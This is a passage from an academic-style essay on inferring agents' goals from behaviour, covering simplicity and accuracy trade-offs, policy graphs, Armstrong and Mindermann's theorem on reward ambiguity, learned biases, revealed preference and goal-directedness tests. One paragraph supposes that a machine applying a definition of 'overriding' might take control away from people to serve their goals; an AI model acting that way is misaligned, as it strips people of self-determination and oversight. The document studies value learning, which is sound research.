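In this experiment, the short rule was less accurate than the enormous model because the rule was slightly wrong, not because a simple rule had to be less accurate. One case doesn't show that every prediction by a large model has a short equivalent, but it does show that the best explanations found so far aren't enough to conclude that more accurate explanations must be more complex.

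### What people find satisfying

If people's judgements of explanations all followed one formula, defenders of a single score would at least have a natural candidate. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni tested such a formula in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*. An explanation gives *rational support* to an action if the action makes sense for a rational person with the beliefs and desires that the explanation describes. For example, being late for a meeting gives rational support to a driver's speeding, but knowing who the first president of the United States was does not.

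In their main story, a woman called Lori arrives last at a meeting and chooses a seat in a row where Alice, Bob and Carol are already sitting. Participants saw where everyone sat and used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 13 explanations, such as "Lori wanted to sit near Alice" and "Lori wanted to sit near Alice and far from Carol". The researchers drew each explanation as a network linking Lori's choice to the things she cared about. They treated simplicity as a prior that favoured smaller networks, and rational support as the likelihood of Lori's choice. Multiplying these gives a posterior probability, which they expected to match the ratings.

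It did not match them very well. A correlation of 1 would mean a model's scores rose exactly in line with the average ratings, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Model | Correlation in the first experiment (105 people) | Correlation in the repeat (85 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity alone | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Rational support alone | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Posterior probability | 0.48 | 0.42 |
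| Simplicity times how well the seat met the goal | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The model in the last row still multiplies two merits, but the probability of Lori's choice isn't one of them. Suppose she wanted to be near both Alice and Bob. Every seat between them would suit her fairly well, so she would be unlikely to pick any particular one. The posterior model therefore gives this explanation a low score. Participants who saw her in such a seat rated the explanation highly, apparently because the seat met the goal. They seem to have ignored that other seats would have met it equally well.

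Simplicity mattered in these experiments, though some of the evidence is weak. When Lori sat close to Alice, participants preferred "near Alice" to "near Alice and far from Bob and Carol" by an average of 1 point in the first experiment and 0.64 in the second. Jern and colleagues point out that tests that treat such ratings as exact quantities can mislead. When they used a method better suited to ratings, they didn't find clear support for this preference.

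In a later experiment, the explanations differed in what a person believed. Participants learned whether someone liked or disliked clowns, saw which section of a theatre the person had chosen, and rated explanations such as "he believed the clown would be on stage A". Rational support alone now correlated with the ratings at 0.92 when the person liked clowns and 0.86 when the person disliked them. Adding simplicity made the predictions worse. Jern and colleagues suggest that participants mentally filled in the missing beliefs, so that all the explanations seemed equally simple. If so, the length of a stated explanation was a bad measure of how simple it seemed to participants.

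A 1984 study by Leddo, Abelson and Gross seems to show that people sometimes prefer complicated explanations. Told that John had chosen Dartmouth College, people thought it more probable that he had two reasons, wanting a prestigious college and Dartmouth having a good course in his subject, than that he had the first. Taken literally, this is a mistake, since an added claim can't make an explanation more probable. But as Jern and colleagues say, many colleges are prestigious, so the second reason helps explain why he chose this one. Asked why John had not stopped at an Italian restaurant, people did not prefer "he was not hungry and he does not like Italian food" to "he was not hungry", which was already a sufficient reason.

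These results count against the claim that people rank explanations by posterior probability, at least when judging how satisfying the explanations are, but not against the claim that people ought to rank them that way when deciding what to believe. Jern and colleagues suggest that people may treat an explanation's quality and its probability as separate things. An observer can find "near Alice and near Bob" satisfying and still judge another explanation more probable.

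### More explanations or more reliable ones

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, measured a trade-off that depends on when an observer is willing to say that an agent intends something. They watched software agents play a cooking game in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it. From 1,500 rounds, they built a *policy graph*, a map of simplified situations that gives the observed probability of each action in a situation and of each situation that may follow.

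An observer proposes a goal, such as delivering soup. For each situation, the graph gives the probability that the agent will achieve the goal. If this probability reaches a threshold *C*, the observer says that the agent intends to achieve the goal. *Interpretability* is the share of the time in which the observer attributes an intention to the agent. *Reliability* is the average probability that an attributed intention will be fulfilled.

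To see why these criteria conflict, suppose an agent spends 20% of its time in situations where it has a 95% chance of delivering soup, 30% where it has a 60% chance, and 50% where it has a 30% chance.

| Threshold *C* | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 52% |

For a fixed set of goals and a fixed graph, lowering the threshold can only add situations with a lower chance of success than those already included, so interpretability can't fall and reliability can't rise.

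The threshold can matter a great deal in a single situation. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), by the same researchers, describes an agent that stands in front of a finished pot of soup, holding a dish. It has a 50.5% chance of going on to serve the soup, because it often leaves the job to its partner. With a threshold of 0.5, an observer would say that the agent intends to serve, but raising the threshold to 0.51 would leave the observer with no explanation of what it was doing. The researchers let whoever wants the explanation choose the threshold.

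The trade-off is more severe for some agents than for others. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time, with an average 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for most of the game. Two other agents couldn't reach the pot or the delivery counter, so none of the proposed goals explained anything they did.

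Changing the threshold doesn't help with those two agents, but adding a goal might. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest goals such as putting an onion on the counter for the other player to pick up. They say that adding goals increases interpretability without affecting reliability. This is true of the existing goals, whose chances of success stay the same. But the overall average reliability can fall if the new goal applies mostly in situations where the agent only just reaches the threshold. An observer could also add so many goals that one fits whatever the agent does, and perfect interpretability would then mean very little.

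A more detailed graph can help too, but not always. The researchers tested each graph by building a copy of the agent from it and seeing how well the copy played. One agent scored about 251 points on average. A copy built from the simplest description of the kitchen scored about 61 points lower than the agent, and a copy built from the most detailed description scored 7 points lower. Another agent scored about 395, and both of its copies scored about 20 points lower. For the first agent, the observer has to decide how much complexity to accept for a more faithful account. For the second, the extra detail improved nothing by this measure, so the simpler description was the better choice.

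## Why accuracy and simplicity do not fix an agent's goal

To say what the robot is trying to do, an observer has to split its policy π into a reward function R and a planner p such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that many different splits give the same policy. They also argue that choosing the simplest split can lead to the wrong goal.

They make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that haven't come up. Watching for longer or moving the lamp would then teach the observer nothing, so if the goal is still uncertain, more data about behaviour won't help.

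### Three ways to explain one policy

Suppose a simplified robot meets only two situations, a lamp on its left and a lamp on its right. It can turn left or right, and it always turns towards the lamp. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner-reward pairs that reproduce any policy exactly. For this robot, they are:

| Planner | Reward for turning towards the lamp | Reward for turning away | What the pair implies |
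|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: turns towards the lamp whatever the reward function is | 0 | 0 | The robot wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | The robot wants to turn towards the lamp and always does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | The robot wants not to turn towards the lamp and always fails |

The greedy pair looks sensible for this robot only because the example is simple. In general, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does. If a woman misreads a timetable and misses her train, this pair implies that she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs *degenerate*. The first two rule out mistakes, and the third makes every action a mistake.

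Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. They call the proof trivial, because p can ignore the reward and always return π. The robot's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to reach the lamp, wanting to avoid it, or wanting to turn left as often as possible.

If each reward for the simplified robot is either 0 or 1, there are 2⁴ = 16 reward functions, because there are two situations with two actions each. There are four policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, a quarter of the planners produce the robot's policy. If the observer thinks every planner is equally probable, whatever the reward function is, the robot's behaviour gives no information about its goal.

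### How wrong a helper could be

Suppose a helper takes over the steering at two junctions, one with a lamp on the left and one with a lamp on the right. The helper wants to earn as much reward for the robot as possible, but doesn't know the reward function. Each action can earn between −1 and 1. The helper's *regret* is the difference between the most reward it could have earned and what it earned on average:

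Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R).

The worst possible regret is 4, when the helper earns −2 and could have earned 2. A helper that tosses a coin at each junction has a regret of at most 2, because it earns 0 on average even when one direction is worth 1 and the other −1. Favouring one direction doesn't lower this maximum, since that direction may be the one worth −1.

Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from Everitt and colleagues (2017). Whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible regret:

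max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how probable the bad reward functions are. Most people would think it unlikely that the robot hates everything it does, but they need a reason other than the robot's turns.

### Where simplicity leads

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out degenerate planner-reward pairs, because those pairs are among the simplest. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

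If a planner and reward function fit the policy, a short program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy. For the indifferent pair, it adds a reward of zero everywhere. For the greedy pair, it sets the reward to 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else, then adds the instruction to take the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore only slightly longer than that description.

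Simplicity also does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner −p, which does with R what p would do with −R. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program.

Suppose an engineer says that the robot wants to reach its charger and mistakes every lamp for one. With some invented lengths, the observer's choice might look like this:

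| Explanation | Errors | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, no reward | 0 | 12 |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever the robot does | 0 | 14 |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | 0 | 16 |
| The robot wants its charger and mistakes every lamp for one | 0 | 30 |
| The same explanation with planner and reward reversed | 0 | 32 |

If the prior halves with every extra bit, the indifferent pair is 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as probable as the engineer's explanation. The engineer's explanation is four times as probable as its reversal, and further observations of the robot's behaviour can't change either ratio.

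### What is proved and what is conjectured

The argument has parts of very different strength.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function is compatible with any policy | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs reproduce any policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest compatible pair | Proved for a "*c*-reasonable" language |
| A reversed pair is within *c* bits of the original | Proved for a "*c*-reasonable" language |
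| A sensible explanation of a human is well above the minimum length | Conjecture |

A language is *c*-reasonable if turning any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its reversal, adds at most *c* bits. It is reasonable if *c* is a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough". Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their claim is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the sensible pair as "0" and gives every other pair a very long encoding. So they first state their results about reasonable languages as "semi-formal", and then prove versions that include *c* explicitly.

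Simplicity can distinguish very well between a goal and its opposite if *c* is large. If reversing a pair added 50 bits instead of the 2 in the robot's table, the original would be about a thousand trillion times as probable as its reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann give no numerical bound on *c*, though they note that the operations are short in ordinary programming languages. Even a small *c* could give the original pair some advantage, as in the table. The degenerate pairs are therefore the greater problem for simplicity, provided that the sensible pair is longer.

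Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments that a sensible account of a person's behaviour is complex. One is that it must specify the person's biases, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for every kind of good.

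However, the policy already contains much of this information, because it includes what the person would pay in each case. So they also argue that deciding what counts as a bias requires information that the policy doesn't contain. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, they argue that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for separating someone's goals from their mistakes, which they consider suggestive but not a proof.

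These arguments don't establish how much longer a sensible explanation is, but even a small difference would matter. Thirty extra yes-or-no choices about what counts as a mistake would make the sensible explanation about a billion times less probable than a rival without them.

### A conflict that weights cannot settle

The earlier disputes over A, B and C were about how many bits an error was worth. That number is irrelevant to the robot's goal, because every explanation in the table has zero errors. They also have the same scope, since each gives the complete policy. The indifferent pair is simpler than the engineer's explanation and no worse on accuracy or scope, so no weighting of these criteria would put the engineer's explanation first. An observer who finds the engineer's explanation more sensible must be using another criterion.

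For prediction, it doesn't matter which pair comes first. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, but physicists can make the same predictions with both. (A commenter points out that the difference could still matter to someone who cares about angels.)

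The choice between these pairs matters if the observer wants to help the robot. If the greedy pair is correct, the observer helps most by leaving the robot alone. If the anti-greedy pair is correct, the observer helps most by stopping it from turning towards lamps. If the indifferent pair is correct, nothing the observer does can help or harm the robot.

Comments on the post give human examples. A man who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or he may want to quit but be unable to wake up without it. We can also say that a man who has never tried heroin wants it and is making a mistake, because if he tried it, he would be happy and behave as if he wanted more. Each explanation can match everything the man in the example does if we attribute the right mistakes to him, but a machine that tried to satisfy his wants would treat him very differently depending on which explanation it accepted.

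### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, premises about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer can't derive these premises from behaviour alone. For example, the observer could assume that the robot's actions usually serve its goals, which rules out the anti-greedy pair. The observer could also assume that a robot is more likely to want a charger than to have no goal.

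People make such assumptions about each other and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Each of us may know some of our own wants directly, without watching our own behaviour, but extending this knowledge to others requires assuming that they are like us. Their behaviour alone doesn't establish that either.

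They compare their result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. This comparison may make the problem seem more about values than it is. Whether someone wanted to catch a train seems to be a psychological fact about her, even if we can't tell from her behaviour. The comparison works better when we judge that one of her actions was a mistake, because that judgement depends on a standard for acting well.

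An appendix to the paper shows why this judgement matters when an agent can influence people. Suppose a woman sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. One explanation is that she is rational and wants it. Another is that the advertisement made her act against her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* a person's reward function as putting the person in a situation where their policy leads to high regret, as measured by that function. The advertisement therefore overrides her reward function under the second explanation but not the first.

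Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this definition has no natural starting point, so failing to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding. A machine that followed the definition might take control away from people to serve their goals better. Armstrong and Mindermann say their framework lacks ideas such as self-determination.

### The reviewers' objections

The conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 published three reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. The reviewer added that the ambiguity of reward functions was well known, and that existing methods still perform well and come with some guarantees. In the final paper, Armstrong and Mindermann accept that these methods can do well on many well-specified problems. For example, a method can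 learn to drive by watching competent drivers without identifying which of their habits are mistakes. But the methods don't do as well on tasks where the people they watch are often wrong.

Another reviewer said that the result about regret was not new, and asked for limits on the constants in the simplicity argument. The draft had assumed that a sensible pair was much more complex than the policy, which the reviewer called strong and unjustified. The authors replied and persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score. The final version presents the claim as a conjecture, which is more accurate.

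### Other measures of simplicity

If measuring simplicity by program length favours the wrong pairs, perhaps the observer should measure it differently. The greedy pair, for example, seems inefficient because the planner has to run the whole policy once for each possible action to find out which one earns the reward. A measure that counts running time as well as length might rule that pair out.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this doesn't affect the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. If the greedy pair's planner can read the program that computes the reward, it can also avoid the delay by finding the policy inside that program and running it once.

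Limiting the complexity of only one part doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in their original form. But someone could combine them, using the indifferent planner when the lamp is on the left and the greedy planner when it is on the right. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect a sensible explanation to be simpler than such a mixture. They also say that the proposals of this kind they have heard mostly come from a wish to avoid the theorem rather than an understanding of planners and rewards.

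### Restricting the planner

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers reward functions from behaviour, usually avoids the problem by assuming a particular planner. This is often a *noisily rational* planner, which takes an action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-run value. In the original example, the robot turned towards the lamp at 36 of 40 junctions. If only the immediate reward matters, this planner implies that turning towards the lamp is worth about 2.2 (ln 9) more than turning away. A planner that favours worse actions to the same degree implies that it is worth about 2.2 less. The choice of planner therefore determines which action is worth more, even though the behaviour determines the size of the difference.

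This method can fail when the mistakes are systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If we assume she is noisily rational, we can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. If we think she puts too much weight on immediate rewards, we might conclude that she enjoys writing all night.

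But a known bias can also help an observer infer an agent's goal. An example in *Human irrationality* (2021) has two rewards of unknown size and a dangerous hole. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows that the agent is optimistic can learn more about its goal from this irrational choice than from the rational one.

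### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They simulated twelve agents in small grid worlds where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, and others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Half of the agents also chose their actions partly at random. A neural network had to infer the planner and the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations.

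Shah and colleagues first assumed that each agent plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out reversed pairs, so they tried two methods that each added an assumption. They gave one method the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks, which it used to learn the planner. The other began with a nearly optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour.

They then measured what share of the possible reward someone would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, and how well each method predicted an agent's actions after the walls moved.

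| Method | Reward earned, average for twelve agents | Correct predictions for the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67% | 61% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn planner and rewards, starting near optimal | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planner and rewards, without that start | 3% | 72% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best and was almost useless for finding the goal. Its average earnings were the same for all twelve agents, which suggests that the rewards it inferred had little to do with what each agent wanted. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem well, because without the assumption that the agent was nearly rational, predictions were more accurate but the inferred goal was much worse.

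When the agent really was optimal, the learned planners earned about 87% of the possible reward, while an exact planner that assumed optimality earned 98%. But when the agent was optimal apart from random noise, the exact planner earned only 9%. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what researchers already know about human biases. They tested only simulated agents, whose true rewards they knew. The claim that we know what a real person wants in 7,000 tasks would itself be a normative assumption.

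### Evidence beyond the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, so a realist can reply that the observer should look at how the agent chooses its actions. An appendix to the paper gives an example in which this helps, where Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been betting confidently, which suggests that his are even stronger. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win money and believe that her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe that his are.

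Her choice is the same in both cases, but she reaches it by different steps. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above one half, she apparently wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in when it is below one half, she apparently wants him to win.

This only works if we know what the parts of her reasoning represent. In a computer program, a variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and a brain has no labels. Looking inside an agent can therefore rule out many explanations, but someone still has to interpret what they find. Interpretation is even harder if the agent has no separately stored goal, as in the messy systems that Carlsmith described.

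Another option is to ask people which of their choices are mistakes. In the laboratory experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck paid people to report which standard rules of rational choice they wanted their choices to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and some of their choices broke rules they had endorsed. Given a chance to reconsider, many changed their choices to fit the rules.

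This is good evidence that those participants regarded their original choices as mistakes. It doesn't refute the theorem, because what people say and how they revise their choices are also behaviour, and so part of the policy. An observer could still claim that the participants simply enjoy revising their choices. To reject this, we have to assume that people's considered judgements are a better guide to what they want than their first choices. That seems reasonable in this case, but people's judgements of their own values can depend on something as minor as the order of the questions.

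### The same problem in economics

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, a method called *revealed preference* that usually assumes people choose rationally. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, prove that even with this assumption and unlimited data, choices can't show which situation is best for a person, because her well-being may depend on the options she had as well as on what she chose.

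Their extreme example is a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death. Her choices are consistent with this order of preference:

1. death, when she has no alternative
2. cake, when she could have chosen death
3. death, when she could have chosen cake.

She would then be best off if someone imposed death on her. Asking her to choose between a situation with only death and one with only cake can't rule this out, because that choice makes both outcomes available to her. We all reject this explanation because of what we already think about death, not because of her choices. A more realistic case is someone who always shares money when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and would prefer not to have the option.

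Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can still infer preferences from choices. Every such inference needs assumptions, so they think economists should choose reasonable ones, which may allow for mistakes. In their main example, a woman bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she prefers a bet that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails to one that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails. Her bet is worth $102.50 on average, and the one she rejected is worth $105. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and if she hasn't seen any tosses, she chooses the better bet.

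If we assume that how much she values money doesn't depend on how the coin lands, she must believe that tails is due after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy. Once we know she believes this, we can work out what she likes from her other choices. Suppose that after three heads, she is offered two bets. The first gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The second gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she prefers the first, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the result she expects, so she likes oranges more than apples.

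A gambler who bets that a streak will end may be committing the gambler's fallacy, or she may be rational and simply like betting on a change. Kőszegi and Rabin accept in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that a fully rational account can always reproduce both the behaviour and the conclusions about well-being. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it is simpler and predicts behaviour in other settings.

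Armstrong and Mindermann think that simplicity favours the wrong explanations, but they consider a different case. Kőszegi and Rabin have only a few choices to explain, and the gambler's fallacy is a short theory that predicts many more. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows every choice the agent would make, so there are no new ones for a theory to predict. Kőszegi and Rabin also compare only explanations that economists would take seriously, which excludes the claim that the woman wants to do whatever she does.

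Their method still has limits. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) describes a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anaesthetics but asks for them during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her, or she may have lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case her earlier choice is better. She made a mistake under both theories, but they imply opposite ways of helping her. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other predictions that distinguish the theories, as scientists do with any competing theories. This could work if the two predict different behaviour elsewhere, but not if each includes enough additional assumptions to match everything she would do.

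Economists still propose assumptions of this kind. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people's mistakes come from cognitive limitations and disappear once they have experienced the options. Economists can then use observed choices to identify a preference that is relevant to a person's welfare. The assumption is plausible for someone choosing between two unfamiliar fruits. But it would also imply that someone who keeps taking heroin after trying it is making no mistake, and many people, including many who take it, would disagree.

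## Judging whether behaviour is directed at a goal

Asking which goal an agent has assumes that it has one. But a robot that turns towards a lamp may have the goal of reaching it, or may simply be reacting to light. Rogers would settle such cases by asking whether a goal explains the behaviour better than other kinds of explanation do. The answer then depends on which criteria make one explanation better than another, and on how those criteria are measured and weighed.

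### Comparing two frontiers

Rogers would make this comparison by drawing a separate frontier for each kind of explanation on his plot of complexity against accuracy and power. If behaviour is goal-directed, the frontier for goals should rise steeply, because a short statement of the goal predicts most of what the agent does. He drew the axes without data because he did not yet know what shape the frontiers would have.

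We can use the robot's 40 turns as data. Suppose we read B as the claim that the robot wants to reach the lamp, and treat C ("always left"), the 30-bit timetable and the list A as explanations without a goal. We can also allow the degenerate goal of making exactly the turns the robot made, which might take 42 bits to describe.

| Bits allowed | Fewest errors with a goal | Fewest errors without a goal |
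|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 | No explanation this short | 10 |
| 10 to 29 | 4 | 10 |
| 30 to 39 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 or 41 | 4 | 0 |
| 42 or more | 0 | 0 |

The frontiers cross, so neither kind of explanation is better at every length. Explanations that use goals do better between 10 and 29 bits and worse between 30 and 41. To get a single verdict, the observer has to pick a length, average over lengths, or use a score to compare the best explanation of each kind. With the earlier scores, the robot counts as goal-directed whenever B ranks first, as it does by code length and when the penalty for an error is moderate.

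The observer also has to decide which explanations belong to which kind. The rule "If the lamp is on the left, turn left, and otherwise turn right" predicts the same turns as B, is about as short, and mentions no goal. If we add it to the last column, the frontiers coincide between 10 and 29 bits, and explanations that mention goals are no longer ahead anywhere.

### The wasp and the weak chess player

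Rogers wants goal-directedness to be mostly independent of competence. If two zebras swim across a river as fast as they can and a crocodile catches one, he would call the zebras equally goal-directed. But if we predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues its goal perfectly, every failure counts as evidence that it doesn't have that goal.

Rogers tries to reduce this problem with his reward-based kind of accuracy. A goal *e* assigns each behaviour *o* a reward *f*(*e*)(*o*) on a standard scale from 0 to 1, and this reward is the goal's *evaluative accuracy*. Rogers suggests requiring that at least one behaviour score 0. Otherwise, a goal that every behaviour satisfies would perfectly explain whatever the agent did.

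Rogers's test case in *Goal-directedness* is a wasp that dies in a sugar trap. Suppose the wasp could have carried 20 loads of sugar to its nest that day and carried 5 before it died. "It wants sugar" then scores 0.25, and "it wants to be trapped" scores 1. If we give full reward for finding any sugar, both goals score 1, so we still have no reason to prefer sugar. Rogers accepts that the wish to be trapped ranks higher for reasonably general choices of the measures, although we have good reason to think that wasps have no such wish.

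He describes a similar problem using an imaginary chess program called Shallow Green, which often loses to a much stronger one. If Shallow Green wins 20 games out of 100, "it wants to win" scores 0.2 and "it wants to lose" scores 0.8.

In the chess case, the problem comes partly from looking only at results. A program that wanted to lose could give away its queen early and lose all 100 games, so Shallow Green's moves are evidence that it doesn't want to lose. A program that moved at random would also do much worse than Shallow Green against the same opponent. The wasp is harder, because it flew into the trap just as an insect that wanted to be trapped would. The observer needs to see it in more situations, such as near a trap with no bait, which a wasp that wants sugar should ignore and a wasp that wants to be trapped should fly into.

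### Adding limits to the explanation

Rogers's own remedy is to include the agent's limits in the explanation. An agent may reason imperfectly, know only part of its situation, or have false beliefs about how the world works. We can specify how many positions Shallow Green examines per move and that it judges them by counting pieces. We can say that the wasp wants to bring food to the nest and overestimates its chance of getting out of the trap.

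Limits on what an animal can tell apart can make its odd behaviour look sensible. Suppose an animal avoids sweet berries, the most nutritious food available, because it can't tell them from poisonous ones. If we value eating a sweet berry at 2 and a poisonous one at −100, avoiding both is best if more than about one berry in 50 is poisonous.

Rogers counts only departures from a default, which is an agent that shares the observer's picture of the world and reasons perfectly from what it knows. Each limit on the agent's knowledge or reasoning therefore makes the explanation longer. Working out what the default agent would do adds nothing to the complexity, however hard the calculation is. This seems to favour explanations based on goals over those based on algorithms, since describing an algorithm means listing its steps.

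Including limits on an agent's knowledge and reasoning also makes it easier to fit any behaviour. Rogers conjectures that an explanation can fit any behaviour as well as possible if just one of its four parts is complex enough, even when the other three are simple. The parts are the goal, the agent's picture of the world, the limits on its knowledge and the limits on its reasoning. He cites a proof by Rohin Shah for the goal, and thinks the argument about degenerate planners more or less covers reasoning. The other two cases are unproved, and he admits that the conjecture isn't yet precise enough to prove. If it is true, accuracy alone can never show that an agent has no goal, so we have to compare explanations by their complexity.

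Explanations of behaviour range from those where the account of the agent's reasoning makes its goal redundant, as with the indifferent planner, to those where the agent optimises perfectly for its goal. Rogers finds it hard to say how far an explanation between these extremes really depends on the goal, so he expects the line around goal-directed behaviour to be very blurry.

### Agents against devices

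Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a probability. They describe a *device* directly by how it responds to inputs, and an *agent* by what it tries to achieve. They give the two kinds equal prior probability, so that by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each likelihood on the right is an average over all the hypotheses of that kind, weighted by their priors.

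A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, has a part that picks moves only by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. But a description of those reactions is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

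To test the measure, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under their agent hypotheses, the triangle wants one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, except for some rate of random errors. Under their device hypotheses, each move depends only on what is in front of the triangle and on its previous move. These two factors have 24 combinations, and there are four possible moves, which gives about 280 trillion error-free devices, compared with four goals. The table shows their results converted to bits, and the lower number in each row marks the better explanation.

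| Behaviour | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Switches from one balloon to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle's slow route suggests that we can judge whether something has a goal separately from how competently it pursues that goal. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the odds are still about 98,000 to 1 that it was an agent, because its wandering was even harder to explain as a set of reactions than as the pursuit of a goal.

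For random movement, the formula gives a 92% probability of a device. This means little, because guessing each of the 100 moves at random would take 200 bits, fewer than either explanation needs. The formula is based on the assumption that one of the two kinds of explanation is right, so one always comes out as more probable, even when both are useless.

The result for switching balloons depends on the decision to let agents change their goal along the way. With this allowed, the agent explanation takes 44 bits, and the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent. If agents have to keep the same goal throughout, the agent explanation takes 133 bits, and the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device. Similarly, one might say that the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but the list of possible goals did not include this one.

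Measuring complexity by program length also limits how far the agent explanation can beat the device explanation. A device's program can contain a goal and a general method for pursuing it, so the agent explanation's advantage is at most the number of bits needed to write down that method. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agent hypotheses spend planning. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of a goal twice. This may give sensible results, but nothing in Bayes' rule determines whether to count it twice or three times.

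### Predicting better than chance

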